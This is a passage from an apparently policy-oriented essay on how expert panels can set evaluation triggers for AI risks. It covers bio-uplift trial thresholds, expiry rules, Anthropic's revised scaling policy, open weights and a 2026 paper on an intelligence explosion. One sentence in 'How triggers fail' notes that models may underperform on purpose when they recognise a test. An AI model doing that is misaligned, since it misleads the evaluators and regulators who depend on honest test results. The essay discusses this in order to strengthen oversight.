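A threshold of 15 would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would usually miss a doubling. A threshold of 10 would catch most doublings, but it would cause a false alarm in one trial out of 13. Over five yearly trials, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 33% with a threshold of 10, compared with 0.5% with a threshold of 15. Which error is worse is a value judgement, so the panel should give the government this table and let it choose. The trigger should also require the AI group to finish at least twice as often as the internet group, so that better online videos do not trigger a rule about AI. The table leaves out this condition, which would make the trigger fire less often.

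In response, developers would have to block detailed help with the most dangerous viruses for everyone except vetted laboratories, and DNA suppliers would have to screen all orders. These duties would begin 30 days after the result. This timeline is realistic only if the government has already passed the law, listed the viruses and set up a way to vet laboratories.

The expiry rule needs the most care, because it determines who benefits if nobody runs the next trial. If the filter requirement lapsed after two years without new evidence, a company that disliked it could refuse to cooperate with researchers. If it continued indefinitely, its supporters would have no reason to pay for another trial. One solution is to end the requirement only after two trials with results below the threshold, and to make developers fund the trials. A company that wants the requirement to end would then have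 a reason to cooperate with the trials. For the same reason, if a developer denies researchers access to a model, the law should treat that model as if it had reached the threshold.

#### How triggers fail

A trigger stops working when its test can no longer distinguish between models, as has happened with written biology tests. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace a metric, not just raise its threshold. Human trials will keep distinguishing between models for longer, but their results describe models that are already out of date. A panel can allow for this delay by choosing a lower threshold than it would for a test with instant results.

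Models may also perform worse on purpose when they recognise a test. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include evaluations that still work when models do this, so the problem has no reliable solution yet.

Companies control many of the existing triggers that are supposed to restrain them, so they can avoid an expensive response at any step, perhaps without conscious dishonesty. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require outside evaluation before a company uses a new system internally, or place independent auditors inside some companies. They compare these auditors to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to the Romanian news report *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* from HotNews.ro.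 The companies would still decide how long to keep that promise.

It is less clear who should set the thresholds instead. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI policy has no established process for forming a scientific consensus and that NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, should develop one. He wrote this before the UN created its scientific panel. A conference could draw on thousands of researchers, but Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, which would be a serious drawback for a body that decides when industry has to stop. A regulator could set the thresholds after a public consultation, with the panel supplying a table like the one above.

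Competition can defeat even a well-designed trigger. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to the results of its dangerous-capability tests. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

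The revision is easy to criticise, but any of the company's rivals would face similar incentives. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff, and does little to make the world safer if a competitor releases an equally capable model a month later. A pledge to pause is therefore least believable in the situation it was written for. Withdrawing such a pledge may even be more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later.

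A panel should therefore conclude that voluntary triggers suit cheap responses, such as an extra filter, and that expensive ones need a law that binds every developer in the market. Such a law doesn't bind developers abroad. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to check whether companies and countries comply with future agreements, which would make it easier for each to stop without fearing that the others will continue.

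### Restrictions that only one camp supports

Some proposals, such as a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, remain divisive however carefully a panel designs them. Casper and Mindermann point out that the risks of publishing weights spread across borders, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. They also say that open models have unique benefits for research and customisation. Both points are right, but worried members will stress the risks and sceptics will stress the benefits.

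The panel can still look for a measure short of a ban that addresses part of the danger. Casper and Mindermann's priorities include testing what an open model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data. They describe this filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A developer could take both steps and still publish its model.

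#### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Experts are even more divided over slowing AI development. The paper by Chan and colleagues is useful here because it gives urgent advice while being open about the uncertainty of its findings. Its 22 contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

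The paper is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. AI systems would do more and more of the research, producing better systems that would do the next round faster. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of millions.

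Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Better AI speeds up progress by adding research labour, but discoveries become harder to make as a field matures, which slows it down. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half after full automation.

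Other obstacles may well hinder an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but if they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Long training runs and tasks that AI cannot do might also slow progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and the paper's main text gives no probability.

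Their advice is more cautious than some headlines suggested. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to pace it, and prepare society for the effects. They do not call for an immediate slowdown, but they propose that governments consider measures such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period and the power to pause particular research projects in data centres. Governments would prepare these powers in advance and use them as evidence emerges.

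A sceptic could accept much of this. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and researchers need those figures to estimate r. An estimate well below 1 would settle much of the argument in her favour.

She might still object to creating the power to pause research, because governments tend to use powers once they have them. Chan and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that a badly written law could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. The law could reduce this danger by requiring a published trigger and a legislative vote before anyone uses the power. But that would take time, and Chan and colleagues also warn that the chance to act may soon be gone once an explosion begins.

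The list of signatories is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because it includes only people who were willing to sign, whereas a government chooses the members of a panel before it knows what they will conclude. HotNews.ro notes that Yann LeCun took no part. Company insiders may also gain from limits that preserve their employers' lead. The paper shows that people from rival companies and universities can agree to prepare for a danger they consider uncertain, but not that AI experts in general would support a slowdown.

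#### What the panel can say

When only one camp supports a restriction, the panel should not recommend it by a narrow vote or leave it out of the report. It can say what someone would have to believe for the restriction to be worth its cost, how many members believe it, and which smaller measures they all support. For open weights, an advisory committee with the imaginary panel's membership might write:

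> "We disagree about whether governments should ban developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models. We estimate that a ban would cost $6 billion in lost research and products and remove 30% of the risk. It would be worth its cost only if the chance of a catastrophe were above 2%. Six of us put that chance at about 0.1%, and six at about 10%. A government should adopt the ban if it shares the higher estimate and reject it if it shares the lower one. All of us recommend that, before publishing a model's weights, developers test what an attacker could do with the model, including by retraining it, because nobody can recall published weights."

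The cost and the 30% are invented, and a real panel would argue about both. If it cannot agree, it should give a range for each and show how the 2% changes. For example, if the ban were half as effective, the break-even probability would double to 4%, which is still between the two camps' estimates. If it were a tenth as effective, the break-even probability would be 20%, and even the worried members should oppose the ban.

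A body that may only assess evidence, such as the UN panel, can publish nearly the same text. It would replace "should reject" and "should adopt" with a statement that the ban would cost more than it saves on the lower estimate and less than it saves on the higher one. It would report what the tests cost, what they can detect, and whether they would be worth the cost on every member's estimate, without recommending them.
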